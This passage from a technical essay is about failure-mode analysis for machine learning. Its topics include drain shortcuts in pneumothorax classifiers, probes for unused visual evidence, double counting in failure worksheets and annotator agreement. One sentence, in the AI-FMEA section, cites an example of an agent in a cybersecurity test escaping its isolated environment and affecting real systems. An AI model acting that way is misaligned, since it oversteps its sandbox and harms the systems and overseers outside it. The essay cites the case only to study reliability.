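A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded whether each test-set X-ray with a pneumothorax showed a drain.

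They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

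These figures support a row such as "misses pneumothoraces without a drain", which is an output error under an input condition, but they don't establish the cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention that X-rays with drains were more common in the data and had more accurate labels, and either could explain part of the gap. The disease itself may also look different in the two groups. Suppose doctors insert drains mainly for large collapses, and a classifier that ignores drains finds 95% of large collapses and 60% of small ones. If 90% of the patients with drains have a large collapse, and 20% of the others do, the classifier will find 91.5% of cases with a drain and 67% of cases without, a gap that could be mistaken for reliance on drains.

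A small gap is also hard to interpret. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still saw signs of a shortcut, because the model's confidence rose in its later layers, as it had in earlier work on networks trained with artificial shortcuts. But they didn't test whether changing the drains changed the output. Also, three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite the automatic label "no drain". Such labeling errors mix the two groups and can make a real gap look smaller.

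### Editing the drain or the disease

Weng and colleagues trained an image generator to add or remove a drain in an X-ray while leaving the rest of the image almost unchanged. They then trained three pneumothorax classifiers on data with different degrees of bias and measured how much each edit changed each classifier's predicted probability of pneumothorax.

| Pneumothorax images with a drain in training | AUC, equally biased test set | AUC, balanced test set | Mean change when a drain is added | Mean change when a drain is removed |
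|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's estimate by 0.22 on average, although the lungs looked the same. The balanced classifier's estimate hardly changed with the same edits, so side effects of the editing probably don't explain the result. Removing a drain had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the edits left traces of the tube or because the classifier also used other signs of treatment.

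The experiment confirms that a network can learn this shortcut and that editing can reveal it. However, Weng and colleagues biased these classifiers on purpose and did not test the one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had examined. That classifier's use of drains therefore remains a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of the gap.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made the opposite edit, removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. Real X-rays of this kind made up only about 1% of the dataset, and the test set had just 16, so the researchers created 628 more. A classifier that was right on 93.3% of the real test images was right on only 17.9% of the edited ones, and reported a pneumothorax in the rest.

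The edits may have left some of the disease visible, so Pérez-García and colleagues also tested a second classifier, trained on other data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the edits evidently worked. The drain is the most likely reason for the first classifier's false alarms, but this edit doesn't isolate it, because any other sign of treatment also stays in the image. The strongest case against a particular classifier would come from making both edits and finding that its answer matches the presence or absence of the drain each time.

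Image generators can learn the same correlations as classifiers. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older method to remove a pneumothorax, the drain disappeared as well. RadEdit therefore uses one mask for the area to change and another for the area to keep. As a further safeguard, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares each edited image with a randomly altered one. Its edits showed that a classifier for fluid around the lungs relied on the view from which the X-ray was taken, a shortcut that accuracy scores had not revealed. A classifier can also treat one disease as a sign of another. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that lets testers check for this by adding a chosen disease to a real X-ray.

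### Information that a network contains but does not use

Researchers can also look for a cause inside the network by training a probe, a small model that extracts a given piece of information from the network's internal activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether an X-ray shows a drain, the network has encoded that information, but its diagnosis doesn't necessarily depend on it.

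An experiment by Fel and colleagues shows that a network can encode a feature without its answers depending much on it. They trained a network to distinguish water birds from land birds, using photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. After ordinary training, it classified only 51.6% of images correctly for the worst combination of bird and background. Adding a penalty for relying on the background raised that figure to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the type of penalty. With some of the penalties, the network still encoded the background, which a probe could identify almost perfectly.

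A probe can also fail to detect information that is there. In another version of the experiment, the researchers applied a method to one layer that removes the background information a linear probe can detect. A newly trained linear probe then had an AUC of 0.59 for the background, not far above chance, but a more flexible probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

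### Visual evidence that is missing or unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to sort the errors of vision-language models by cause. If a model answers that a red traffic light is green, it may never have encoded the red, which they call a visual-representation failure, or it may have encoded the red and then failed to use it, which they call a visual-utilisation failure.

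The researchers tested two fairly small open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 6,074 photographs from a dataset in which annotators had marked objects and their properties. The models had to name the colour, material or shape of an object by choosing from a list, for example of 11 colours.

Both models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that the language part of the model updates layer by layer. The image comes before the question, so these tokens can hold information only about the image. In normal use, the model's last step converts such a list into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The probe, VELens, applies this step to the visual tokens at every layer to rank words for each patch.

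For a question about a yellow car, the probe scores each patch of the car by the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks above eight of the other ten colours, the score is 0.8. The probe averages the scores over the car at each layer. A simple classifier, trained on the annotators' records of each object's properties, combines the averages from all layers into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car, and the evidence counts as encoded only if both probes return yes.

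On objects with known properties, the best combination of probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Combining layers matters because evidence for different properties appears at different depths. In Qwen, the probe could detect an object's material in early layers, but colour became much clearer only near the final layer.

### Bounds on each share

The simplest estimate of unused evidence is the share of errors for which the probe finds the evidence. This was 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. But the probe is sometimes wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds by altering the images in two ways. They added noise to the object, which weakens the evidence, and blurred everything around it, which makes the object stand out.

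Let *p* be the share of errors for which the probe finds the evidence in the original image. Let *p*(noise) and *p*(blur) be the corresponding shares for the altered images. The true share *u* of errors with unused evidence then lies within these limits:

1 − (1 − p) / (1 − p(noise)) ≤ u ≤ p / p(blur)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe finds the evidence in 80 of the original images, 50 of the noisy ones and 90 of the blurred ones. The lower bound is based on the assumption that when the evidence is missing, the probe returns "no" at least half the time, as it does for noisy images. If the evidence were missing in more than 40 of the original images, the probe would have returned "no" for more than 20 of them, but it did so for only 20. The evidence is therefore missing in at most 40, and at least 60% of the errors involve unused evidence.

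The upper bound assumes that when evidence is present, the probe finds it at least as often as it does in blurred images, which is 90% of the time. The probe found evidence in 80 cases, so at most 80/0.9, or about 89, can contain any.

For the real models, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, so most errors in both would be failures to use the evidence. The upper bound is less informative. Blurring raised the probe's detection rate for LLaVA only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the limit at about 97%. (Veikherman and colleagues don't explain why this 86.5% differs from their main estimate of 84.4%.)

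The lower bounds can be too high if the probe recognises missing evidence less often in the model's actual errors than in noisy images. In a photograph of a banana in near darkness, the visual tokens might favour "yellow" because the language model associates bananas with that colour, even though the colour isn't visible. The probe would then find evidence that the image doesn't contain. It might make this mistake less often on noisy images, because noise over the banana hides what the object is as well as its colour. If the probe in the 100-error example returned "no" for only 40% of the cases with missing evidence, the evidence could be missing in 50 of the errors, and the true share of unused evidence would be 50%, below the supposed minimum of 60%.

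### Testing the diagnosis by changing attention

Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing the language model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They multiplied the weights from the words to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4, before the model rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. This should help if the model had encoded the evidence but not used it, and should make little difference if the evidence was missing.

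The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. It also turned 4.74% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

The difference supports the diagnosis for the errors as a group, but it doesn't confirm the label on any one error, since about three quarters of the errors in the first group stayed wrong. Some of the corrections in the second group may be luck, because a wrong answer that changes at random to one of the other 10 colours will be right one time in ten. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, the probe may find evidence more often in clear, simple images, where any change is more likely to help.

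"Evidence not used" is still a broad cause. A model that gives the wrong colour for a car may have used information from the car next to it or favoured a colour that is common for cars. The attention test points to a more specific mechanism for only some of the errors it corrected.

The method also works only for a limited set of questions. It would need major changes to cover counting or the relation between two objects. For a question such as "Which company made this car?", an error may come from missing knowledge rather than faulty perception of the car, and the two-way split has no category for that cause.

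### An attribution tree with five outcomes

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) study questions that need outside knowledge in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They sort each answer with a series of tests on the model's behaviour. After removing every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank image, they used 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

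The first test checks whether the model recognises what the picture shows. To pass, the model must answer yes to a question such as "Is this a pale tussock moth?" and no to three versions with the wrong name. A model that answered at random would pass one time in 16. The remaining tests lead to five outcomes, and the table gives the range of results across the four models.

| Outcome | Result of the tests | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
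|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Doesn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Visual-evidence failure | Recognises the subject until the researchers degrade the image | Created artificially | Created artificially |
| Unknown fact | Recognises the subject, but answers wrongly even when the question names it | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | Answers correctly only when the question names the subject | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
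| Success | Recognises the subject and answers correctly | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |

An unrecallable fact resembles the unused evidence in the previous study, but the information the model fails to use is a stored fact rather than something in the image. The percentages from the two studies aren't comparable because the questions differ, with one study using questions about what colour a car is and the other about where a moth comes from. Both studies find that most errors occur after the model has taken in what it needs from the image.

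Vo and colleagues do not treat their labels as "causal ground truth" or assume that every error has a single cause. A model may recognise a moth well enough to pass the yes-or-no test but represent it too vaguely to retrieve the right fact. Naming the moth in the question may not cleanly distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it fails to recall.

The order of the tests also affects how failures are classified. Suppose a model fails to recognise 20 species and has not learned where 15 of them live. The tree tests recognition first, so it puts all 20 under "unknown entity", but supplying the names would correct only five answers.

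Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each branch from the model's activations before it answered. The probes distinguished degraded images from unknown subjects with a score of 97.0 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for random guessing. They could barely distinguish unknown from unrecallable facts, the distinction that depends most on what the model knows; the best probe scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

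In a final experiment, the researchers used the predicted outcome to choose a form of help, which GPT-5 then provided. For example, it supplied relevant information when a fact was unknown. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. This gain is useful but is weak evidence that the labels are right, because a model will often answer correctly once it has the relevant facts, whatever caused the original error.

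### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

Testers who edit a drain out of an X-ray already suspect that the classifier relies on it. Explanation methods may not identify such a shortcut for them. A common type produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Weng and colleagues show that this map can include the shortcut without singling it out, so an expert still has to interpret it. Because a drain often crosses the lung, a bright patch there could mean that the classifier used the drain or the lung behind it. Heat maps can also be unstable, and several different explanations may fit the same output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations computed after training may be ineffective for detecting spurious correlations that the user doesn't already know about.

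Fel and colleagues have since automated part of the search. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active for each image. They kept the 120 of its 12,288 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to rate how likely each feature was to be a spurious cue, without giving it any drain labels. The highly rated features included those for chest drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border.

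These ratings identify only possible causes of failure, because they did not measure whether the classifier relied on the features. The language model assessed what each feature showed, and it could draw on general medical knowledge that a drain is a treatment and not a symptom. It might not flag a cue that medical texts never mention.

The evidence for that came from retraining. In the training data, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. An ordinary classifier trained on this data got 33.3% right for the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. A classifier penalised for relying on the features that the language model had flagged matched or exceeded the balanced classifier's accuracy. At least some of those features had therefore been causing errors, although the result doesn't show which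 ones. The small test set weakens the finding, because each combination had only 25 patients and one patient changes the figure by four points. The researchers also used drain labels to select the images from which they calculated the penalty, so the search partly depended on already suspecting drains.

### How far interpretability could name causes by December 2026

Interpretability research aims to explain how a network's internal activity produces its outputs. If it fully succeeded, engineers would have something like a parts list for a trained network, which they currently lack.

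Two leading groups have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them down into components, but a complete account had proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

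As part of that work, the team investigates individual incidents in which a model did something it shouldn't have, to find out what was going on inside the model and which parts of the situation influenced its decision. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have improved, and Anthropic uses them in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

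Engineers filling in a worksheet can use interpretability to investigate an error that has already happened or to test a cause they suspect. They can't yet use it to list all the causes of error in a network.

### Exhaustive splits and open lists

The split between missing and unused evidence is complete by definition. For any question it covers, the model either encoded enough evidence or did not, so every error belongs to exactly one of the two rows and their shares add up to 100%, as a transistor's failure shares do. The measurement is uncertain because researchers see only the probe's result, and they also have to decide how much evidence is enough.

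The attribution tree is similarly complete because each test has only two results. An engineer can keep adding tests to make the rows more specific without losing any errors, but one row always contains the errors that the tests haven't explained. In the tree, an answer that is wrong for an unforeseen reason can end up under "unknown fact" even if the model has learned the fact, so that row works much like "other" on a hardware checklist.

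A list of specific mechanisms, such as reliance on drains or on printed text, is more informative but has no clear point at which it is complete. Fel and colleagues could find a shortcut only if the autoencoder represented it as a feature, the feature was among the 120 they kept, and the language model labelled it as spurious.

Engineers can measure how many known errors a list of confirmed causes explains. Suppose a classifier raises 100 false alarms. Editing out the drain corrects 30, and editing out the printed text corrects another 10. The other 60 have no confirmed cause, and engineers can't tell from these tests whether one more mechanism produces them or 20.

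## Overlap between rows, and records that keep the three descriptions apart

One internal cause can lead to different output errors. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains can miss a collapsed lung that has no drain and report a collapse in a healed lung that still has a drain. The same output error can also have different causes. The classifier may miss one collapse because it relies on drains and another because small collapses were labeled wrongly in its training data. An input condition such as an underexposed X-ray can lead to misses in some patients and false alarms in others.

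The relations between outputs, conditions and causes are therefore many-to-many, and an engineer who lists all three in one column will describe many errors more than once. Rows of the same kind can also overlap, since an object can be occluded at night, but TIDE's six error types don't.

### Counting the same miss twice

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 100 people in testing. Sixty of the misses happen at night, 50 involve a partly hidden person, 25 involve both and 15 involve neither.

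| | Partly hidden | In full view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Day | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A worksheet with one row for night and one for occlusion lists 60 misses in the first and 50 in the second. These add up to 110, but the detector made only 100 misses. The 25 that involved both night and occlusion are counted twice, so the two rows cover only 85 different misses and leave out the other 15.

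The overlap can change an occurrence rating. If the detector encountered 5,000 pedestrians, the two rows have rates of 1.2% and 1.0%. An engineer who adds these rates to get one for both conditions gets 2.2%, but the correct figure is 1.7%. On the scale in Lindsey's NASA handbook, a rating of 2 starts just above 2%, so the double count alone would raise the rating.

The engineer could avoid this by using rows that don't overlap: "night only", "hidden only" and "both", with 35, 25 and 25 misses. But if the team investigates only rows with at least 50 misses, it would investigate both of the original rows and none of the new ones, even though the detector is no safer.

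### Credit for two fixes

Overlap also makes it hard to say how much a fix achieved. Suppose one team improves the detector at night and another improves it on partly hidden people, and each fix works perfectly when its condition occurs alone. Either fix might be enough to eliminate the 25 misses with both conditions, because brightening the image could make a partly hidden person recognisable, and a detector that has learned to use partial outlines could recognise that person in the dark. Or the detector might need both fixes to find these people.

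| The 25 misses with both conditions | Night fix alone | Occlusion fix alone | Sum | Both fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fix is enough | 60 | 50 | 110 | 85 |
| Both fixes are necessary | 35 | 25 | 60 | 85 |

If either fix is enough, the teams can truthfully report 60 and 50 corrected misses, and their manager may believe that the detector has no misses left. If both fixes are necessary, the teams' separate results add up to 25 fewer corrected misses than the fixes achieve together.

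Testing the fixes one after the other gives a correct total, but the credit each fix gets depends on the order, as it did when Bolya and colleagues corrected detection errors in sequence. If either fix alone is enough, the night fix gets credit for 60 misses when it comes first and 35 when it comes second. If both are necessary, these numbers swap. Averaging over the two orders gives the night fix 47.5 and the occlusion fix 37.5 in both cases. The averages add up to 85, but they are the same whether the fixes duplicate each other or depend on each other. To find out which is true, the engineer has to test four versions of the detector on the same images: the original, one with each fix, and one with both.

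### One crash that fits three rows

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The car approached at 45 miles per hour. Its automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It didn't predict her path correctly either. The crash can be recorded as a row under each definition.

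| Row defined by | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| Output error | System gives a pedestrian the wrong class and predicts the wrong path |
| Input condition | Person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk |
| Internal cause | System is unable to classify and predict the path of a pedestrian crossing midblock |

Each row is a fair description, but a company that added up the crashes in all three would count three deaths instead of one.

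Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The car's recorded data directly establish the output error. The input condition combines several facts, and one can't tell from a single crash which of them mattered. Street lamps lit the road, and the system had tracked the woman for more than five seconds, so darkness did not prevent detection. The label "bicyclist" suggests that the bicycle mattered more than the darkness. An engineer who filed the crash under "night" might collect the wrong test images.

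The third row is based on an NTSB finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's functional limitations, including this inability. Listing the inability as a cause nearly restates the error. A more useful entry would name the part of the design, data or training that caused the inability.

Other failures besides the wrong classification also contributed to the death. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design didn't allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of a crash, and it relied on the human operator to take over. She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In a worksheet for the perception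 system, these facts belong with the effects and controls, because they explain why the error was fatal.

### A worksheet that mixes the definitions

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI systems ranging from classifiers to groups of cooperating agents. Their AI-FMEA table lists twelve failure modes with their typical causes, detectable signs and controls. Three of the twelve each correspond to a different definition.

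| Failure mode | Meaning | One sign of it | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The inputs, or their relation to the correct answers, change over time | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Input condition |
| Hallucination | The model produces statements without support | Missing citations | Output error |
| Miscalibration | The model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right | Errors made with high confidence | Internal cause |

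A single error can belong to all three rows. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and a report-writing model then describes, with 99% confidence, a fracture that isn't there. The change of machine is a case of drift, the invented fracture is a hallucination, and the misplaced confidence is a sign of miscalibration.

The same property can also fall under different columns. Pan and colleagues call shortcut learning a model failure in their text, but the table lists the nearly identical "surface-cue reliance" as a cause of brittleness.

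They defend a different kind of overlap. They divide AI failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and the network or governance around it. They call these perspectives complementary because a severe incident may involve several or all of them. In one of their examples, an agent in a cybersecurity test escapes its isolated environment, keeps going, affects real systems and exposes weak oversight of the test. At least six of the twelve rows span more than one level.

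This is a good reason to examine an incident at every level, since each level has its own controls. But Pan and colleagues include drift, hallucination and miscalibration in their description of the first level, so the argument doesn't justify listing them as parallel entries in one column.

The overlap between rows does no harm when the table is used as a checklist, but a reader who assigns frequencies to the rows and sums them will count some failures twice. The table has no column for occurrence, and Pan and colleagues warn elsewhere that incident counts are not rates unless someone has recorded how much the system was used.

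Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It lists six unintended failures, including "distributional shifts", "common corruption" (such as noisy or tilted images) and "incomplete testing". If a team tests a detector only on sharp images and the detector then fails on noisy ones, the failure fits all three.

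### Rules that allow one label per error

A team can prevent double counting by giving each error a single label, but it then needs a rule for choosing the label. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models that answered questions about photographs and wrote captions. The study has three main error categories. In "object blindness", the model fails to identify a prominent object. In "semantic drift", it identifies the object but gets a detail wrong, such as the colour. In "prior bias", it gives an answer typical of such scenes, regardless of what the image shows. A fourth category covers spatial or counting errors, and a fifth covers everything else.

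Each error gets the label of its "most proximal cause", which Erol defines as the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. This rule gives one label only when exactly one correction would be enough. For the 25 missed pedestrians who were both in the dark and partly hidden, it gives two labels if fixing either condition would be enough and none if both need fixing. The Tempe crash has the same problem, because a correct classification and path prediction might have let the car brake in time, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

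Erol's categories also mix outputs with causes. If a model calls a green banana yellow, "semantic drift" describes the wrong answer and "prior bias" is a likely explanation for it.

The labels depended heavily on what applied the rule. A program that compared words assigned every caption error to object blindness. When GPT-4o sorted the errors from the same kind of text, also without seeing the images, object blindness accounted for 17.2% of the larger model's caption errors in the three main categories and 46.6% of the smaller model's. For example, the smaller model replied that some boats were not seaworthy when the correct answer was "yes". It had plainly recognised the boats, but the program labelled the error object blindness because the reply didn't contain the word "yes".

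Single labels can also make a list look more complete than it is. GPT-4o sorted 100 of the larger model's wrong answers to questions. The three main categories have shares of 27.8%, 51.9% and 20.4%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding, but these are shares of only 54 errors. Another 24 were spatial or counting errors, and 22 were in the category "other".

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) instead sort faults in cameras, radar and laser scanners by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults. If heat bends a camera's housing and the detector then misplaces a pedestrian, this is a hardware fault under their rule, although the error closest to the output is the wrong position. They allow the same phenomenon to appear in two categories if it acts through different mechanisms. For example, heat causes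 a hardware fault when it bends the housing and a calibration fault when it slowly shifts the camera's settings.

They also have a fifth category, "synergistic", for faults that arise when several sources interact. This covers cases that Erol's rule doesn't settle, but it loses detail because all 11 possible combinations of the four basic categories (six pairs, four triples and one set of four) share one label.

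Possenti and colleagues' software adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to sensor data and records the category of each, so the root cause is easy to find. But on the road, an engineer sees only a blurred image, which could come from a broken stabiliser or condensation on the lens.

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failure to the earliest error that contributed to it. The paper examines 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers or act in simulated homes. In one run, an agent processing expenses read a grade of B as an A at step 26. It therefore applied an allowance of 100% instead of 80% at step 75, and entered too large an amount at step 83. The rule assigns this failure to step 26 and ignores earlier mistakes that the agent corrected. A rule based on the last wrong decision would assign it to a later step, though either rule would count each failure only once.

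### Several labels per error

In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an error have as many labels as apply. They asked vision-language models 6,650 questions about driving scenes and examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Their nine labels include overlooking an important visual cue, inventing an object and reasoning illogically. If a model overlooks a turn signal and then draws a conclusion that breaks the traffic rules, the error gets two labels.

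To label reasoning on a large scale, they trained a smaller model on 1,500 examples that people had labelled. On 180 other examples, its labels matched the human labels exactly in 65.36% of cases, matched them partly in 11.51% and were wrong in 23.13%. They don't report how often two people chose the same labels, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is due to model error.

Multiple labels preserve the overlap, so an engineer can count the errors that have at least one label and those that have any given pair. But the labels don't record how the two in a pair are related. One of the nine labels is "generalization deficit", meaning poor performance in unusual situations such as roadworks. If a model invents a barrier at a construction site, the error may get this label along with "hallucination". The record then contains a probable cause and an output error but doesn't show which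 is which.

### What annotator agreement measures

Researchers often support a list of failure modes by reporting how well annotators agree on the labels. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88.

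That is the value for MAST, a list of 14 failure modes that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems in which several language-model agents work together. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it by analysing 150 records of such systems with expert annotators. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's three groups as flaws in the system's design, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

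A kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed closely, but the rows can still overlap. If two annotators both mark the same 60 missed pedestrians as "night" and the same 50 as "partly hidden", kappa is 1 for each label, even if 25 of the misses have both labels.

MAST's groups overlap heavily in use. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the list to conversations between agents, with a language model as the judge. Before the agents had any extra training, 88.2% of the conversations had a design failure, 67.8% a coordination failure and 58.8% a checking failure. These figures add up to 214.8%, so the average conversation had failures from more than two groups. The total could not exceed 200% unless some conversations had all three, so at least 14.8% of them did. Some of this overlap may be due to the judge applying labels too freely.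 The kappa of 0.88 does not rule this out, because it comes from people labelling other conversations.

Rows that don't overlap can also produce poor agreement between annotators. No image shows both day and night, but annotators may disagree about dusk. If two annotators each call half of 100 images "night" and they disagree on 20, kappa is only 0.6.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failures at several stages of conversations between agents, and a conversation could fail at more than one stage. Their agreement on the first stage, measured with a kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.398. This is much lower than MAST's 0.88, but the two figures are hard to compare because kappa depends on how common a label is. Two annotators who agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of 0.8 if each uses the label half the time, but only about 0.44 if each uses it 90% of the time.

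Agreement between annotators also does not show that a list of failure modes is complete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a failure in which forecasting agents settled on a midpoint to reach consensus. No single MAST entry clearly fits this failure, but annotators could still all choose the nearest one.

High agreement between people also doesn't guarantee agreement between the language models that now do much of this labelling. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models could disagree on the detailed type of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

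Two annotators labelled each Fine-MFA run independently, a model reviewed their work, and the annotators then agreed on one answer. Zhao and colleagues report no kappa or other coefficient for agreement between the annotators before this discussion. The best combination of model and tools matched the final answer 52.96% of the time for the stage at which the error arose, 33.33% for the mechanism and 22.59% for both. These figures measure the model's skill, but low scores could also partly reflect labels on which reasonable people would differ.

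### Separate fields for output, condition and cause

An engineer can record several descriptions of each error in separate fields instead of choosing one label. Software engineers have done this for decades. In 1992, Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification, which separately records a defect's type (what the programmer had to correct), trigger (the condition that exposed it) and impact (its effect on the customer). Suppose a booking program crashes on busy days because two processes overwrite each other's data. The type is a timing error, the trigger is a heavy workload and the impact is poor reliability.

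Zhao and colleagues record the origin of an agent's error in two fields. The stage field has six options for where in the process the error arose, such as observation, reasoning or action. The mechanism field has nine options for how it arose, such as misinterpretation or the use of outdated information. For the misread grade, the stage is "representation", because the error appeared when the agent described the worksheet, and the mechanism is "misinterpretation".

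They also wrote questions to separate neighbouring labels, such as whether an agent working with a wrong value misread it, or read it correctly but assigned it to the wrong person. These questions reduce overlap within a field but don't eliminate it, and some runs also have a secondary mechanism.

Separate fields can reveal changes that a combined score hides. Zhao and colleagues removed all the images from 125 runs in which the text alone was enough to verify the correct diagnosis. The best model's accuracy then rose from 52.8% to 63.2% in identifying the stage and fell from 29.6% to 24.8% in identifying the mechanism. A score that combined the two labels rose by only 0.4 points out of 100.

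For the pedestrian detector, three records might look like this.

| Field | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output error | Missed pedestrian | Missed pedestrian | False detection |
| Lighting | Night | Day | Dusk |
| Occlusion | Legs hidden | None | Not applicable |
| Suspected cause | Reliance on visible legs | Unknown | Reliance on visible legs |
| Test of the cause | Showing the legs corrects the miss; brightening the torso doesn't | None | Removing one of two thin posts corrects the error |
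| Effect | Car does not brake | Car brakes late | Car brakes without need |

Lighting and occlusion have separate fields, so one record can show that an error happened in the dark and involved a partly hidden person. From 100 such records, the engineer can count 60 misses that happened at night, 50 that involved a partly hidden person and 85 that involved at least one of these conditions. The worksheet's rows are then summaries of the records, and the engineer can regroup the records without relabelling them. Searching for "reliance on visible legs" also finds both a miss and a false detection, which a list of output errors would separate.

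The cause field takes the most work to fill in. An annotator can usually see at a glance that a street is dark, but testing a cause means editing the image and running the detector again. A programmer often learns a software defect's type by correcting it, but retraining a network changes many weights at once, so even if it corrects an error, the engineer may not find out what was wrong.

Many cause fields will therefore stay empty. Suppose the team tests 40 of the 100 misses for reliance on legs and confirms it in 25. The true number could be anywhere from 25 to 85, because the other 60 are untested. If the team chose the 40 at random, it can estimate that about 62 or 63 of the misses have this cause. If it chose images in which the legs looked suspicious, it can't extrapolate from them. The form should accept "unknown", because an annotator who has to enter something will guess, and a guess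 looks the same as a finding in the final count.

Adding fields to a record also leaves fewer errors in each combination of values. Six stages and nine mechanisms make 54 combinations, so Zhao and colleagues' 270 runs average only five each. An engineer can still count each field separately but will rarely have enough examples to compare combinations.

The team also has to fill in the condition fields for a sample of correct detections because, as with discovered slices, a count of errors alone doesn't show whether a condition makes the detector worse.

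When the team trains a new version of the detector, the condition fields remain valid because they describe the images. A program can update the output fields by running the new version on the same images. The team has to test the causes again, because the new version may miss the same person for a different reason.

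## Which mitigations each kind of failure mode suggests

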